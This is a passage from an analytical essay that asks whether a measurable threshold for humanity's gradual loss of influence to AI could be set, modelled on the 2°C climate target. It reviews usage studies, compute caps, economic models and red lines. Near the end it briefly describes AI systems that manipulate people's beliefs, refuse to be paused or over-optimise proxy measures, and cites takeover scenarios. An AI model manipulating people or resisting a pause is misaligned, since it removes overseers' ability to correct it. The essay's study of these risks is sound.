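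The study also looked for signs of actual harm. In 0.048 percent of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief and often acted on it. In 0.018 percent, they had done something that didn't fit their values, such as sending a message and then writing "it wasn't me". Sharma and colleagues think these figures are probably lower bounds, because people who regret following advice may not return to tell the chatbot.

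#### How far to trust the rates

The rates are less certain than their decimals suggest. Sharma and colleagues tested the grading model on 50 conversations, where it matched a human's grade exactly 74 percent of the time and came within one level 96 percent of the time. That is respectable agreement, but a test this small can't reveal rare errors, which matter because the severe rate of 0.076 percent is only about 1,140 conversations. If the model wrongly graded one in 200 of the 110,000 conversations as severe, those mistakes would make up nearly half of the 1,140. The first filter probably lowers the rates, since in a separate test it discarded about 12 percent of the conversations with moderate or severe potential.

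Sharma and colleagues also used data from one company's product and analyzed each conversation in isolation. They expect rates to differ between providers and say their results should not be taken as precise estimates.

The data on changes over time came from more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common, particularly from about June 2025, although it stayed below 10 percent. The rise also appeared within the riskiest subjects, so a shift in what people talk about can't explain all of it. But people who rate conversations are not typical users, and the mix of people doing so may have changed. For instance, as the models improved, fewer people may have complained about simple failures, which would leave a larger share of troubled conversations in the sample.

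Users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment above average. Ratings were also high where users had come to believe something false, and fell below average only where the signs of harm often included regret. Customer satisfaction is therefore a poor indicator of this kind of disempowerment, and a company that trains its AI on such ratings could make the problem worse.

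#### From one person to a society

Sharma and colleagues argue that their findings could affect society. They expect people to compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. If the work of such teams reflects distorted judgments but costs less, it could crowd out work that expresses what people want. The study doesn't measure whether this is happening. It has no data on markets, elections or institutions, and it doesn't follow anyone across conversations.

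Even with perfect data, the definition would miss some disempowerment. It covers only whether people see their circumstances clearly and act on their own values within them, so a prisoner can be situationally empowered. Every citizen could likewise be well informed and true to their values in a country where nothing they did affected the outcome. Sharma and colleagues accept that gradual disempowerment could occur with or without the kind they measure, so their rates could fall to zero while the loss that Kulveit and colleagues fear continued.

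### Delegation and the capacity to reverse it

AI companies also publish data on what people delegate to their systems. Anthropic's Economic Index sorts conversations by whether the user works with Claude or hands it a whole task. Full delegation with little discussion rose from 27 to 39 percent of conversations in roughly the first eight months of 2025, but by November collaboration was again more common than automation. A reversal this quick probably reflects new features and new users more than a lasting transfer of control. The share of delegated conversations is also a poor measure of stakes, since it counts delegating a spreadsheet formula the same as delegating a decision to dismiss someone.

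Researchers can also follow people after a conversation ends. In 2025 Lennart Luettgau and colleagues had about 2,300 people in Britain talk to a chatbot, some of them about their health, career or relationships. Around three-quarters of those who received such advice later reported following it, but they had no lasting gain in well-being. This is better evidence of influence than a transcript, though people also follow advice from doctors and friends.

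Other researchers assess how well a society could cope. The Societal Capacity Assessment Framework, which Gandhi and colleagues proposed in 2025 and tried out on Australia, scores a country on the conditions that make it vulnerable to an AI risk, its ability to respond to a shock, and its ability to adapt over the longer term. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (Simons, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) applies the framework to companies that supply AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out tasks with software tools. A company adds to vulnerability when its products spread into critical services. It helps society respond by giving customers tools to detect failures, and helps society adapt by restricting risky uses or sharing what it learns from mistakes.

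Simons and colleagues tested this on Microsoft's public documents. These show what the company offers and promises, but disempowerment depends on what its customers do. The framework also began with cyberattacks and with chemical and biological dangers, where there is a shock to recover from, but gradual disempowerment might never produce a shock.

Capacity is still a useful idea here, because delegation matters less if people can undo it. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that handing decisions to AI is not permanent disempowerment as long as people keep real decision rights, other options and institutions that can change the arrangement. Organisations could test part of this by switching off an AI system for a week and recording which decisions their staff can still make. Banks and hospitals already rehearse for computer failures, but there seem to be no public figures on how well they could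 manage without AI.

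## AI limits and models patterned on climate policy

None of these measures has a limit attached. Researchers who have proposed limits for AI or modeled its effects have mostly used quantities that are easier to count. Some of them openly copied climate policy.

### A 2°C target for computing power

In March 2023, Nardo's *The 0.2 OOMs/year target* proposed a limit on growth in training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. The proposal was a counterpart to the 2°C climate target, which Nardo admired because it gave governments, companies and campaigners a single measurable goal. An OOM is an order of magnitude, or a factor of ten, so the compute used in the largest training runs would grow by 58 percent a year (10^0.2 ≈ 1.58), instead of more than tripling as it had been.

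The cap on any one model is

log₁₀(cap) = 24 + 0.2 × (year − 2022).

For 2026 this gives 24.8, or about 6.3 × 10^24 operations. For 2023 it gives 24.2, or about 1.6 × 10^24. OpenAI had released GPT-4 two weeks before the proposal, and Nardo put its training at 2.8 × 10^25 operations:

2.8 × 10^25 ÷ 1.58 × 10^24 ≈ 18.

The world had therefore already exceeded the limit 18 times over when it was proposed, and under the formula OpenAI would have had to wait until March 2029 to release GPT-4. Nardo welcomed that delay, expecting society to need five to ten years to adapt to a shock the size of ChatGPT. Developers instead kept increasing the computation used for training. The research institute Epoch AI estimated that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 operations to train Grok 4, released in July 2025, which is more than 100 times the cap for that year.

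Nardo's design avoids one weakness of climate negotiations by fixing the starting point at January 2022, so nobody can get a looser cap by delaying an agreement. Nardo also attached no policy or official justification to the number, so that people could support it for different reasons. Cointe and colleagues saw the same advantage in the vagueness of 2°C.

But the proposal is closer to WBGU's limit on the rate of warming than to its 2°C limit. Nardo's cap rises a hundredfold every decade, so it slows growth without ever stopping it, to allow time to adapt. The cap also applies to each model separately, so a thousand companies could each train a model just under it, whereas a carbon budget covers everyone's emissions together.

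### Why compute is a weaker driver than CO2

A limit on CO2 works because each tonne causes about the same warming, regardless of who emits it or when. The effect of each operation of training compute grows over time, because better algorithms make it possible to train a more capable model with the same compute. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) cites studies that found the compute needed to reach a given test score halves every 9 to 16 months.

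Nardo saw this problem and suggested counting an "effective training footprint". If a new method needs only a tenth of the operations for the same result, each operation counts as ten. This fixes the measure but makes the target much stricter. If the operations needed for the same result halve every 9 to 16 months, efficiency gains alone add 0.23 to 0.40 OOMs a year to the effective footprint, which already exceeds the permitted 0.2. Developers would have to cut actual operations by 6 to 37 percent every year to comply. If the cap covered only actual operations, effective compute could still grow by a factor of 2.7 to 4 each year. Someone would also have to decide how much each new method had improved efficiency, and the result would depend on the test used.

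For example, the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3 model, released in December 2024, did better than the original GPT-4 on standard tests. Its published size and training data imply that its final training run took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, less than an eighth of the estimate for GPT-4. Without the adjustment for efficiency, V3 would have been legal under Nardo's cap in 2025, four years before GPT-4 would have been. Newer models don't always use more compute, even within one company. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, released earlier that year.

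Developers can also get more out of a trained model by letting it compute for longer when people use it, for example by generating many answers and choosing the best. *GATE* represents this as

capability = training compute × (extra computing at use)^(1/m),

where m is between about 1 and 2. With m = 2, spending 100 times as much computing on a task has the same effect as a model trained with 10 times as much. The exchange works only over a few orders of magnitude, so a training cap would still have some effect. But Nardo's footprint does not count computing at the time of use at all.

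Compute is more useful as a trigger for scrutiny than as a ceiling. If a harmless model crossed the threshold, its developer would have to do some tests and paperwork under a trigger, while a ceiling would ban the model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, the same figure as Nardo's cap for 2027. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) likewise describes compute as a first way to identify models that need closer evaluation.

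Neither use is very informative about disempowerment. A cap on training would probably delay it, which could be valuable if institutions used the time. But models under the cap could still replace staff and officials, and the number of training operations doesn't show who makes the decisions.

### GATE, an integrated assessment model of automation

Epoch AI built *GATE*, which it calls an integrated assessment model, to simulate how AI and the economy affect each other. The model has three modules.

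The first module converts spending into effective compute, which is the number of operations adjusted for better algorithms. Society can buy chips or pay for research into hardware and software. If H is the yearly computing capacity that a dollar buys and S is the efficiency of the software, a unit of effective capacity costs 1 ÷ (H × S). Better hardware improves only new chips, but better software also improves every chip already in use. Costs rise steeply if society expands computing capacity too fast, and about 30 percent of chips wear out or become obsolete each year.

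In the second module, effective compute determines the share of work tasks that AI can do. The share rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. Suppose that AI can do 10 percent of tasks now, that further automation starts at 10^26 operations, and that AI can do everything at 10^32. At 10^29, halfway between the two on the logarithmic scale, the share is

0.10 + 0.90 × 0.5 = 55 percent.

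Compute left over from training runs the trained systems, which the model counts as "digital workers".

The third module combines people, digital workers and capital to produce output, part of which pays for more AI. Tasks depend on each other, so the ones that only people can do hold back the rest. For example, suppose AI multiplies the work done on half of all tasks by 1,000 and nothing else changes. With a fairly strong dependence between tasks (an elasticity of substitution of one half), the total labour input becomes

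1 ÷ (0.5 ÷ 1,000 + 0.5 ÷ 1) ≈ 2

times its old level. If the displaced workers move to the other half of the tasks and double the work done there, the total roughly quadruples.

An imaginary planner then chooses all the investments, and how to divide compute between training and use, to maximise

∫ e^(−(β−g)t) × [c^(1−η) − 1] ÷ (1−η) dt.

Here c is consumption per person, β is the rate at which the planner discounts the future, g is population growth, and η means the same as in DICE. The two models have nearly the same objective but include different risks.

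| | DICE | GATE |
|---|---|---|
| What the planner chooses | Saving and emission cuts | Saving, chips, research and how to use compute |
| What the planner maximises | Discounted welfare from consumption | Discounted welfare from consumption |
| Main chain of effects | Output to emissions to warming | Investment to compute to automation |
| How harm enters | Damage function | No equivalent |
| Typical result | An optimal level of warming and a carbon price | Paths of growth, investment and automation |

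GATE's most important omission is a damage function. If modellers set climate damage to zero in DICE, the optimal policy would be not to cut emissions at all. GATE similarly gives its planner no reason to slow AI. Users can cap training runs to imitate regulation, but a cap cannot raise welfare, because nothing in the model improves when AI advances more slowly. GATE can therefore help estimate how much growth a cap would sacrifice, but not whether the cap would be worth it.

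GATE also leaves out human influence. Its state variables, the quantities it carries from one moment to the next, are labour, capital, chips, hardware efficiency, software efficiency, the largest training run and total effective compute. One representative household receives all consumption, so it makes no difference who owns the AI. The current version doesn't calculate wages, so users can't get labour's share of income from it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that competing companies push people out of their roles, but the model has a planner instead of competing companies. An outcome in which people grew richer while AI made every important decision would count as a great success in GATE.

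Epoch AI lists many of the model's limitations, including scarce training data, competition between companies and new kinds of work that people might do, but it doesn't list political influence. Some of the assumptions are much harder to check than those in climate models. Nobody has observed an economy close to full automation, and even the optional version with an uncertain planner assumes that AI will eventually be able to do every task. Pindyck's complaint that modellers can get almost any result by choosing the inputs applies at least as strongly to this model.

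In 2024 the economist Charles Jones included harm in a model of AI by weighing faster growth against a yearly chance of human extinction. In his model, growth justified surprisingly large risks when η was 1, but only far smaller ones when η was 2 or more. Extinction is simpler to model than disempowerment, however, because it ends consumption. A damage function for lost influence would need an estimate of how much influence people lose at each level of automation and a value for that loss, neither of which exists.

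### Floors and ceilings

In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) reject maximising one quantity. They start from the Doughnut, a diagram by the economist Kate Raworth. Its inner ring represents social floors, such as enough food and education for everyone, and its outer ring represents ecological ceilings. The aim is to stay between them. Meeting one floor does not make up for missing another, so better internet access can't compensate for hunger, although it could in a model that adds everything up in dollars.

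A hypothetical scenario, not a forecast, illustrates how to use the diagram. In it, AI improves health, education, energy access and connectivity, but worsens employment, equality and social cohesion. It also reduces the pressure from land clearing and nutrient pollution, but increases the pressure on the climate and water supplies.

The Doughnut limits social outcomes directly, so it comes closer to limiting disempowerment than any compute cap does. Raworth's floors include political voice, although it isn't among the outcomes that O'Neill and colleagues say AI would change. Her 2017 version measured political voice with an index of voice and accountability. Such an index would probably fall if free elections ended, but it might not change if people still voted and politicians left the decisions to AI.

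O'Neill and colleagues also suggest limits on inputs, including "compute budgets" and caps on the energy that data centres use. Governments could make compute budgets tradable, as the European Union has done with carbon emissions since 2005. Suppose a regulator issues permits for 100 units of compute and gives 50 to each of two companies. If a unit is worth 5 million dollars to the first company and 2 million to the second, both gain when the second sells a permit to the first for 3 million, and the total permitted compute stays at 100 units.

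No government has tried this for AI, and the analogy with carbon is weak in two ways. To hold effective compute steady while algorithms improve at the rates above, the regulator would have to withdraw 40 to 60 percent of the permits every year. It also matters a great deal who holds the permits, unlike with CO2. If the richest companies bought most of them, the cap would hold, but control over AI would become more concentrated.

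Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, would instead limit the AI system's agency. (LLMs are large language models, the technology behind chatbots.) They divide agency into three parts: how rigidly a system sticks to its preferences, how far it works without asking people, and how persistently it pursues a goal when something gets in the way. They propose measuring each part with simple statistical probes of the network's internal activity, then adjusting that activity until the measurement matches a chosen setting between −1 and 1. Regulators could set stricter limits for risky uses and a hard ceiling for all systems, which Boddy and Joseph compare to emission standards.

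The method still needs testing, and nobody knows how much harm corresponds to a setting of, say, 0.5. It also shares a gap with emission standards, which limit what each car emits but not how many cars people drive, so total emissions can rise even if every car complies. Similarly, a company could replace its whole staff with obedient AI systems that all stay below the ceiling. Agency limits address AI that resists control, but gradual disempowerment could happen without any resistance. The limit on how much a system can work without people comes closest to addressing this problem, but it could be met by having people approve work they haven't read.

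### Intolerable risks and red lines

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to define thresholds beyond which severe risks from their models would be intolerable. Raman and colleagues compare three ways to set them. A compute threshold limits an input, a capability threshold limits what a model can do, and a risk threshold limits the probability and severity of harm. Risk thresholds are closest to what people care about, but estimates of the risk of rare disasters may give only a broad range. Companies therefore mostly use capability thresholds as an imperfect substitute.

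The paper recommends a margin of safety. For dangerous knowledge about weapons, it suggests setting the limit well below human expert level, perhaps halfway, especially for models that anyone can download and modify. Unlike WBGU's half-degree margin, which loosened its upper temperature limit, this one makes the limit stricter. Many of the numbers are still missing. One sample threshold, for example, refers to misinformation whose reach grows by "x%" and whose engagement passes "y%".

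Raman and colleagues' framework addresses disempowerment more fully than most. Their thresholds for loss of human oversight include models that can copy themselves or substantially speed up AI research. They also consider a system intolerable if it can displace a substantial number of jobs without adequate safeguards, leaving "large subpopulations becoming impoverished with no means to subsist". That covers much of absolute disempowerment, but not relative disempowerment, in which people are comfortable but have little say. The paper counts a basic income as a safeguard, although dependence on state payments is one of Kulveit and colleagues' concerns.

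Other campaigners want governments to agree on prohibitions. In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates and AI researchers, launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which asked for an international agreement by the end of 2026 on AI uses and behaviours too dangerous to allow under any circumstances. The organisers' examples included AI control of nuclear weapons and systems that copy themselves without permission. These red lines limit particular uses and capabilities, so they could stop a sudden loss of control more easily than a slow transfer of ordinary decisions to AI.

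By late November 2026 governments had not reached such an agreement. The closest was a statement on 21 September by 22 political leaders, including those of Germany, Canada and Australia. According to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), they called for mandatory testing and asked United Nations members to explore a new institution that would bring governments together when AI crosses defined capability thresholds. The statement does not define those thresholds. Article 2 also lacked a number, but it was part of a binding treaty, while the statement binds nobody. The United States, China, Britain and France were not among the listed signatories. On 24 November the UN secretary-general urged countries to establish safeguards within a year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026).

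Separate talks on autonomous weapons bear more directly on disempowerment, because such weapons could replace soldiers who can refuse orders. António Guterres had wanted negotiations on an agreement to begin by 2026, and seven countries proposed starting them. But delegates in Geneva agreed on 21 November to spend two more years working on a possible accord, without committing to binding rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Activists blamed Russia and the United States for blocking stronger language. Governments could not agree on a rule to keep people in control of force, even though such a rule would not need a threshold for society's overall loss of influence.

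## Whether a disempowerment threshold could be defined or would mislead

A threshold for society's overall loss of influence needs a quantity that people can measure and act on. In *A scientific critique of the two-degree climate change target*, Knutti, Rogelj and colleagues say that a target quantity should relate clearly to the goal, be observable now and in the past, respond to people's actions in known ways, and be easy to explain. Global temperature largely meets these requirements. A limit shared by many countries also needs a quantity that can be added up across places, and the people measuring it must not depend on what they measure.

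### Which conditions more data could meet

The quantities that governments considered before settling on temperature all had clear meanings, but researchers still disagree about what disempowerment is. Sienicki and Sienicki score human agency from 0 to 1, where 1 means strong influence over the direction of civilisation. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) concerns a single person. Its index compares how well someone could have met their original goals without an AI adviser and how well they can expect to meet them after relying on one. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) looks at the range of goals that people could achieve, but leaves out their power to influence other people, and therefore most of politics.

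These quantities can move in opposite directions. Someone with an excellent AI assistant might achieve far more of their own goals while their government stops listening to anybody. More data can't settle which quantity matters, but governments could agree on one, so this condition could in principle be met.

The lack of a baseline is easier to fix. Nobody measured human influence in 1900 or 2020 in a way that could serve as a baseline, but researchers could start keeping records this year and measure changes from there. This baseline would be a convention, like 1850–1900 for temperature, and would not imply that people had the right amount of influence then.

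Culture is the exception because its baseline can move. In *Memetic Capture*, Sahoo (2026) proposes a Cultural Human Influence Index that includes the ratio of the variety of AI-made culture to the variety of human-made culture. If AI-made culture scores 1.5 for variety and human-made culture scores 3, the ratio is 0.5. If human-made culture then narrows to 2, perhaps because people imitate AI, the ratio rises to 0.75 although AI-made culture has not changed. Sahoo acknowledges that someone would then have to recalibrate the measure. But he also thinks cultural loss is hard to notice because it changes what people want, and the people recalibrating the measure would have changed too.

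#### The missing link to something controllable

A carbon budget is possible because the TCRE, the ratio of warming to total emissions, is nearly constant. The closest attempt at an equivalent for AI comes from Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, who derive a threshold for AI capability from a model of how people lose skills. Human capability H and the share of tasks that people delegate, D, both run from 0 to 1, and H changes at the rate

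α(H + 0.01)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD.

The first term is learning, which requires practice and some existing skill. The second is forgetting, which grows with delegation. People in the model delegate more when the AI's capability, K, exceeds their own and when others around them delegate.

In simulations with 100 people, average human capability stays above 0.8 as long as K is below 0.8. It falls to 0.59 when K is 0.85 and to 0.16 when K is 0.9. Park and colleagues put the threshold at about 0.85, where the fall is steepest, but it ranges from 0.82 to 0.92 under other settings.

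Park and colleagues place real systems on this scale by dividing an AI model's scores on four tests by those of human experts and averaging the ratios. GPT-4 gets 0.86, or 0.83 with a lower published estimate of its bar exam result, so whether the world crossed the threshold in March 2023 depends on how that one exam is graded. All the later models they scored are well above the threshold.

The paper calls the threshold a hypothesis derived from its model, not an established fact. The data support the rates of forgetting, but not the sudden collapse. After 12 weeks of working with AI, endoscopists detected 21 percent fewer precancerous growths without it, and students who had practised with GPT-4 scored 17 percent lower in exams taken without it. One measurement per field is enough to fit a forgetting rate, but not to test the shape of the curve.

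The study of students also suggests that no stable link exists. The decline disappeared when they used a version of GPT-4 that gave hints instead of answers, so how much skill people lose depends on the product's design and not only on the AI system's capability. Influence depends on still more factors, including who owns the AI and what the law allows. Researchers may find rough relationships within one profession or country, but there is probably no constant for the whole world, so this condition seems to fail in principle.

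*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment explicitly or implicitly assume uninterrupted progress in AI. A threshold date forecast on that assumption would move whenever progress slowed.

#### Harm, adding up and independence

Data on how much harm different levels of disempowerment cause is mostly missing. Some courts, hospitals and benefit offices delegate far more to AI than others, and researchers could compare how well people can still challenge these institutions' decisions. Large losses of human influence to AI are harder to study because no society has experienced them. No society has lived through 3°C of warming either, but climate scientists can draw on physics and past climates. Historical cases of lost influence, such as dictatorships, are a weaker guide because, as Kulveit and colleagues point out, those regimes all still relied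 on people.

Adding up influence across places is a deeper problem. Knutti and colleagues report that regional warming scales roughly with the global average, which makes the average informative. But there is no reason to expect people's influence in Kenya to rise and fall with people's influence in Germany. Influence is also partly relative, so giving every voter a second vote would not increase anyone's influence.

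In 1998, the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Mitchell Stevens examined commensuration, their term for putting unlike things on one scale. It makes decisions easier, but it can also conflict with what people value. Espeland had studied a planned dam that would have flooded the land of the Yavapai community at Fort McDowell in Arizona. Officials could include the land when they compared options, but the Yavapai denied that any payment could substitute for it. People may feel the same about their vote or their language. An analyst can still combine these things into a total, but it will depend on exchange rates that many of those people reject.

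The last condition is that the measurement be independent of the companies it concerns. Scientists can measure temperature without relying on fossil fuel companies, but much of the data on AI use belongs to the companies that sell it, and Sharma and colleagues needed Claude to grade conversations with Claude. Outside researchers with legal access to the data could correct much of this. Official status alone would not guarantee independence. The World Bank ended its *Doing Business* ranking of countries in 2021, after investigators found that staff had altered China's data under pressure from the bank's leaders.

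Independence becomes harder to preserve as AI advances. In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described a world in which very few humans understand the most important domains. People there could not check a measurement of their own influence without relying on AI. The independence condition would then fail in principle, because the loss of influence would have removed the people able to measure it.

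### One score from three

Suppose researchers nevertheless agreed on scores from 0 to 1 for people's influence over the economy, culture and the state. Society A scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1. Its people are well paid and make their own culture, but they have almost no say in government. Society B scores 0.5 on all three.

| Method | Society A | Society B | Ranked higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.63 | 0.50 | A |
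| Geometric mean | 0.43 | 0.50 | B |
| Minimum | 0.10 | 0.50 | B |

The arithmetic mean adds the three scores and divides by three, so a gain in the economy cancels an equal loss in the state. The geometric mean is the cube root of their product, (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1)^(1/3), and a very low score pulls it down sharply. The minimum is just the lowest score. With a threshold of 0.45, society A would be safe by the first method and in danger by the other two, although the measurements are the same.

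Even with the geometric mean, the result depends on the weights. If the state counts for a quarter of the total instead of a third, society A's geometric mean rises to 0.52 and A overtakes B. With the arithmetic mean, A stays ahead until the state counts for half of the total.

The ranking also depends on where the scale's zero is. Suppose researchers decide that people with a score of 0 for the state still had some influence, and stretch the scale downwards. A's score for the state becomes 0.30 and B's becomes 0.61. Neither society has changed, but the geometric means are now 0.62 for A and 0.53 for B, so the order reverses. Warming is a difference between temperatures, so it doesn't depend on where the thermometer's zero is.

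The United Nations faced the same choice with its Human Development Index, which combines income, education and life expectancy. In 2010 it switched from an arithmetic to a geometric mean so that success in one area would make up less easily for failure in another. The economist Martin Ravallion showed that the new formula put so little value on longer life in poor countries that such a country's score could rise with slight economic growth while its people died younger.

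None of the three methods accounts for how the areas affect each other over time. Kulveit and colleagues expect losses to spread, because whoever controls the state can use it to weaken people's position in the economy and culture. That would put society A in serious trouble. But its people could also use their money and free culture to win back the state, while society B has no area of real strength. Which society is safer depends on how the three areas affect each other, which nobody has measured.

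### The case for setting a number anyway

The people who first proposed 2°C also knew little about where a limit should be set. Nordhaus disliked his own method, and WBGU's result depended on a rounded margin, but the number still became useful. Cointe and colleagues argue that a temperature limit lets people rule out some emission pathways and challenge the policies that lead to them. By 2010 UNEP could use the limit to calculate that emissions in 2020 would be at least 5 Gt above the level consistent with 2°C.

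A rough number also helps rivals coordinate. In the 1950s, the economist Thomas Schelling asked people where they would meet a stranger in New York without communicating, and many chose Grand Central Station. The station need not be the best place to meet, as long as each person expects the other to choose it. Knutti and colleagues describe 2°C as a "focal point" of this kind. Companies that would keep people in charge of major decisions if their competitors did the same also need a shared expectation, which a rough disempowerment threshold could provide.

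Numbers can protect people who have little power. In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter concluded that the US Army Corps of Engineers adopted strict cost-benefit rules largely because powerful opponents distrusted its engineers' judgment, while French state engineers, who were trusted more, kept more discretion. A published threshold would likewise give citizens a way to challenge officials who insist that people are still in control.

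Targets also create a demand for evidence, as the 1.5°C target did for the IPCC's later report. OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* describes a workshop where some participants said that AI was too new for the precise risk limits used in aviation and nuclear power. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss limits for it.

Above all, waiting to limit AI may leave people unable to respond. A government that underestimated warming in 1995 still had a parliament, a tax office and engineers in 2025. Christiano told the podcast AXRP (2021) that people who hand more and more to AI will eventually be unable to "roll back those changes". Society can loosen a limit that proves too strict, after losing some growth, but there may be nobody left with the authority to tighten one that proves too loose.

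This is a good answer to anyone who demands certainty about the right level, but it helps less when there is no agreed variable to measure. In 1996, the European ministers knew which instruments would measure warming, even though they did not know whether 2°C was safe. Companies can't coordinate on keeping people in charge of half of all major decisions if each company defines "major" for itself.

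### How a threshold could mislead

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once officials use it for control. He was referring to the relationship between the money supply and the rest of the economy, which central banks hoped to exploit. Campbell (1976), in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change*, concluded more broadly that the more people rely on a social indicator for decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it and the more it distorts the activity it is meant to monitor.

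The American psychologist Donald Campbell gave the example of contractors in Texarkana schools whose pay depended on how much their pupils' test scores improved. They taught the pupils the answers to questions on the test. Espeland and Michael Sauder later found that some American law schools similarly gave their own graduates temporary jobs to improve the employment figures used in their rankings.

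Indicators of disempowerment would be easy to manipulate. If a threshold limited the complexity of legislation, ministries could keep laws short and move the detail into guidance written by AI. If it set a minimum share of culture made by people, publishers could credit AI-written work to a human editor. Temperature is harder to manipulate, because falsifying emissions data does not change thermometer readings.

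AI could make the problem worse. In a 2019 essay that Kulveit and colleagues quote, Christiano warned that machine learning would increase people's ability to "get what we can measure". *Critiquing "What failure looks like"*, which disputes that this is likely enough to worry about, summarises his argument that easy-to-measure goals are always easier to pursue than hard-to-measure ones, but that the difference is much larger for machine learning than for people and their institutions. AI systems may therefore push a measure far beyond the range in which it matches what people want.

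An AI system told to keep an influence index above 0.5 would test this directly. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* considers systems that would increase a measure of human power and distribute it fairly. It finds that they might strategically manipulate people's beliefs and sometimes refuse to let people pause them. People lose influence in both cases, and this could result from a system trying to maximise that influence.

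A threshold can also make everything on the permitted side seem safe. The UN's expert dialogue rejected the idea that warming up to 2°C was safe, and climate scientists had much better evidence about warming than anyone has about human influence. If the rule were that measured influence could not fall below 0.45, a drop from 0.9 to 0.5 would be allowed, even though people would have lost almost half of it.

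People would also disagree about whose influence counts. AI could move power from officials to citizens, from workers to shareholders or from one country to another, and average influence might hardly change. Sienicki and Sienicki note that their score leaves the distribution of influence unresolved. In *The Seductions of Quantification* (2016), the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry followed the creation of global indicators on violence against women, human trafficking and human rights. She found that people with expertise and money shaped the indicators early on, and that the indicators relied heavily on existing data. AI companies hold much of the expertise and data on AI, and a disempowerment indicator would be used to judge their products.

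Sahoo wants randomly selected citizens' assemblies to set the weights of his cultural index instead. That would reduce the companies' influence but raise another problem, which he admits he can't resolve. A community might freely choose more AI in its culture and so lower its own score. Overruling the community to protect the score would take away the influence the index is supposed to measure.

Even an accurate warning is useless if nobody can act on it. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes human institutions that lose skilled staff through repeated crises and delegate more as a result. Formal ways to challenge AI decisions then fail because they need the staff who have left. In the paper's simulations, these safeguards delay the point of no return from 15–20 years to 25–35 years but don't prevent it. These figures follow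 from the model's assumptions and are not forecasts. The mechanism is plausible, though, and it supports both sides. It is a reason to act early, but also a reason not to trust a limit that people would enforce only after most of the loss had happened.

One overall threshold would therefore probably mislead more than it helped. Early action is needed, but an index with arbitrary weights would be a poor way to prompt it, and institutions under pressure could satisfy the index without keeping people in control. These problems are not a reason to stop measuring. *Lessons Learned from the History of Social Indicators* describes a recurring pattern in which people start out extremely optimistic about indicators, then become too pessimistic when social change doesn't follow. Numbers with a narrower purpose avoid many of the objections.

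### Limits and tests that don't need a total

#### Separate floors

Governments could set a minimum score for each area instead of combining the scores. With a minimum of 0.3, society A would fail because of its score for the state, however well it did elsewhere. Nobody would have to decide how much culture makes up for a lost vote, although someone would still have to choose each minimum. But a society that scored 0.31 in every area would pass, despite being weak in all of them.

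Shu and Wei (2026), in *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility*, apply the same idea to AI's authority. AI systems should have no authority over decisions that are very costly to reverse, no direct control over critical resources such as weapons or energy systems, and only slow, externally reviewed growth in their own powers. Their reason is that small risks accumulate. If each action has a probability p of contributing to an irreversible loss, the chance of at least one in N independent actions is

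1 − (1 − p)^N.

With a one-in-a-million risk and a million actions, that is about 63 percent.

Shu and Wei also present a theorem that humans keep the greatest control if all three limits hold, but its conditions already assume most of the conclusion. The limits are still much more concrete than an index. An auditor can check whether software has permission to shut down a power station, but it is harder to check whether the person who approves the shutdown has really considered it.

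#### Limits on the rate of change

A limit on the speed of loss does not require knowing the right level. Under Sahoo's plan for culture, for example, regulators must review the cause if any part of the index falls by more than a set number of points within 12 months. Limiting the speed of loss also gives people time to adapt, which was the purpose of WBGU's limit on the rate of warming.

Slow losses can still pass unnoticed. If a fall of five points in a year triggers a review, influence could fall by four points every year, from 0.9 to 0.5 in ten years, without triggering one. Shu and Wei's limit on the growth of AI's powers has the same weakness, because small permitted increases every year can add up indefinitely. A second trigger over a longer period would help, such as a review after any fall of more than ten points in five years.

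Knutti and colleagues note that natural variability makes short-term limits on warming problematic, and that limits on longer trends have received little attention. Social data are noisy too. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) suggests that methods similar to time-series forecasting might detect disempowerment early. It also warns that small losses of control could escape notice until people have given up their authority.

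#### Tests of whether people can take tasks back

Regulators could require regular switch-off tests, in which staff do an AI system's work themselves. Park and colleagues recommend such "fire drills", and American aviation regulators already encourage pilots to fly by hand at quiet moments.

People may need a lot of practice without AI. In simulations by Park and colleagues with an AI capability of 0.9, doing a fifth of all tasks without AI nearly doubles human capability, from 0.16 to 0.31. They emphasise the improvement, but people still lack about 70 percent of full capability. To stay above one half, people have to do 40 percent of the tasks themselves, and few companies would accept that unless their competitors had to do the same.

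The pressure that Campbell described does less damage to drills than to an index, because an organisation that wants a good result has to keep competent staff, which is what the test is for. Managers could still choose an easy week or bring in extra people, so outsiders should pick the date.

But skills are only part of influence. A benefits office might work well by hand while the public has no say in who receives benefits. A fuller test would also check whether elected officials can change an AI system's instructions, whether appeals reach a person who can reverse the decision, and whether a city can leave its supplier.

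#### Triggers for review

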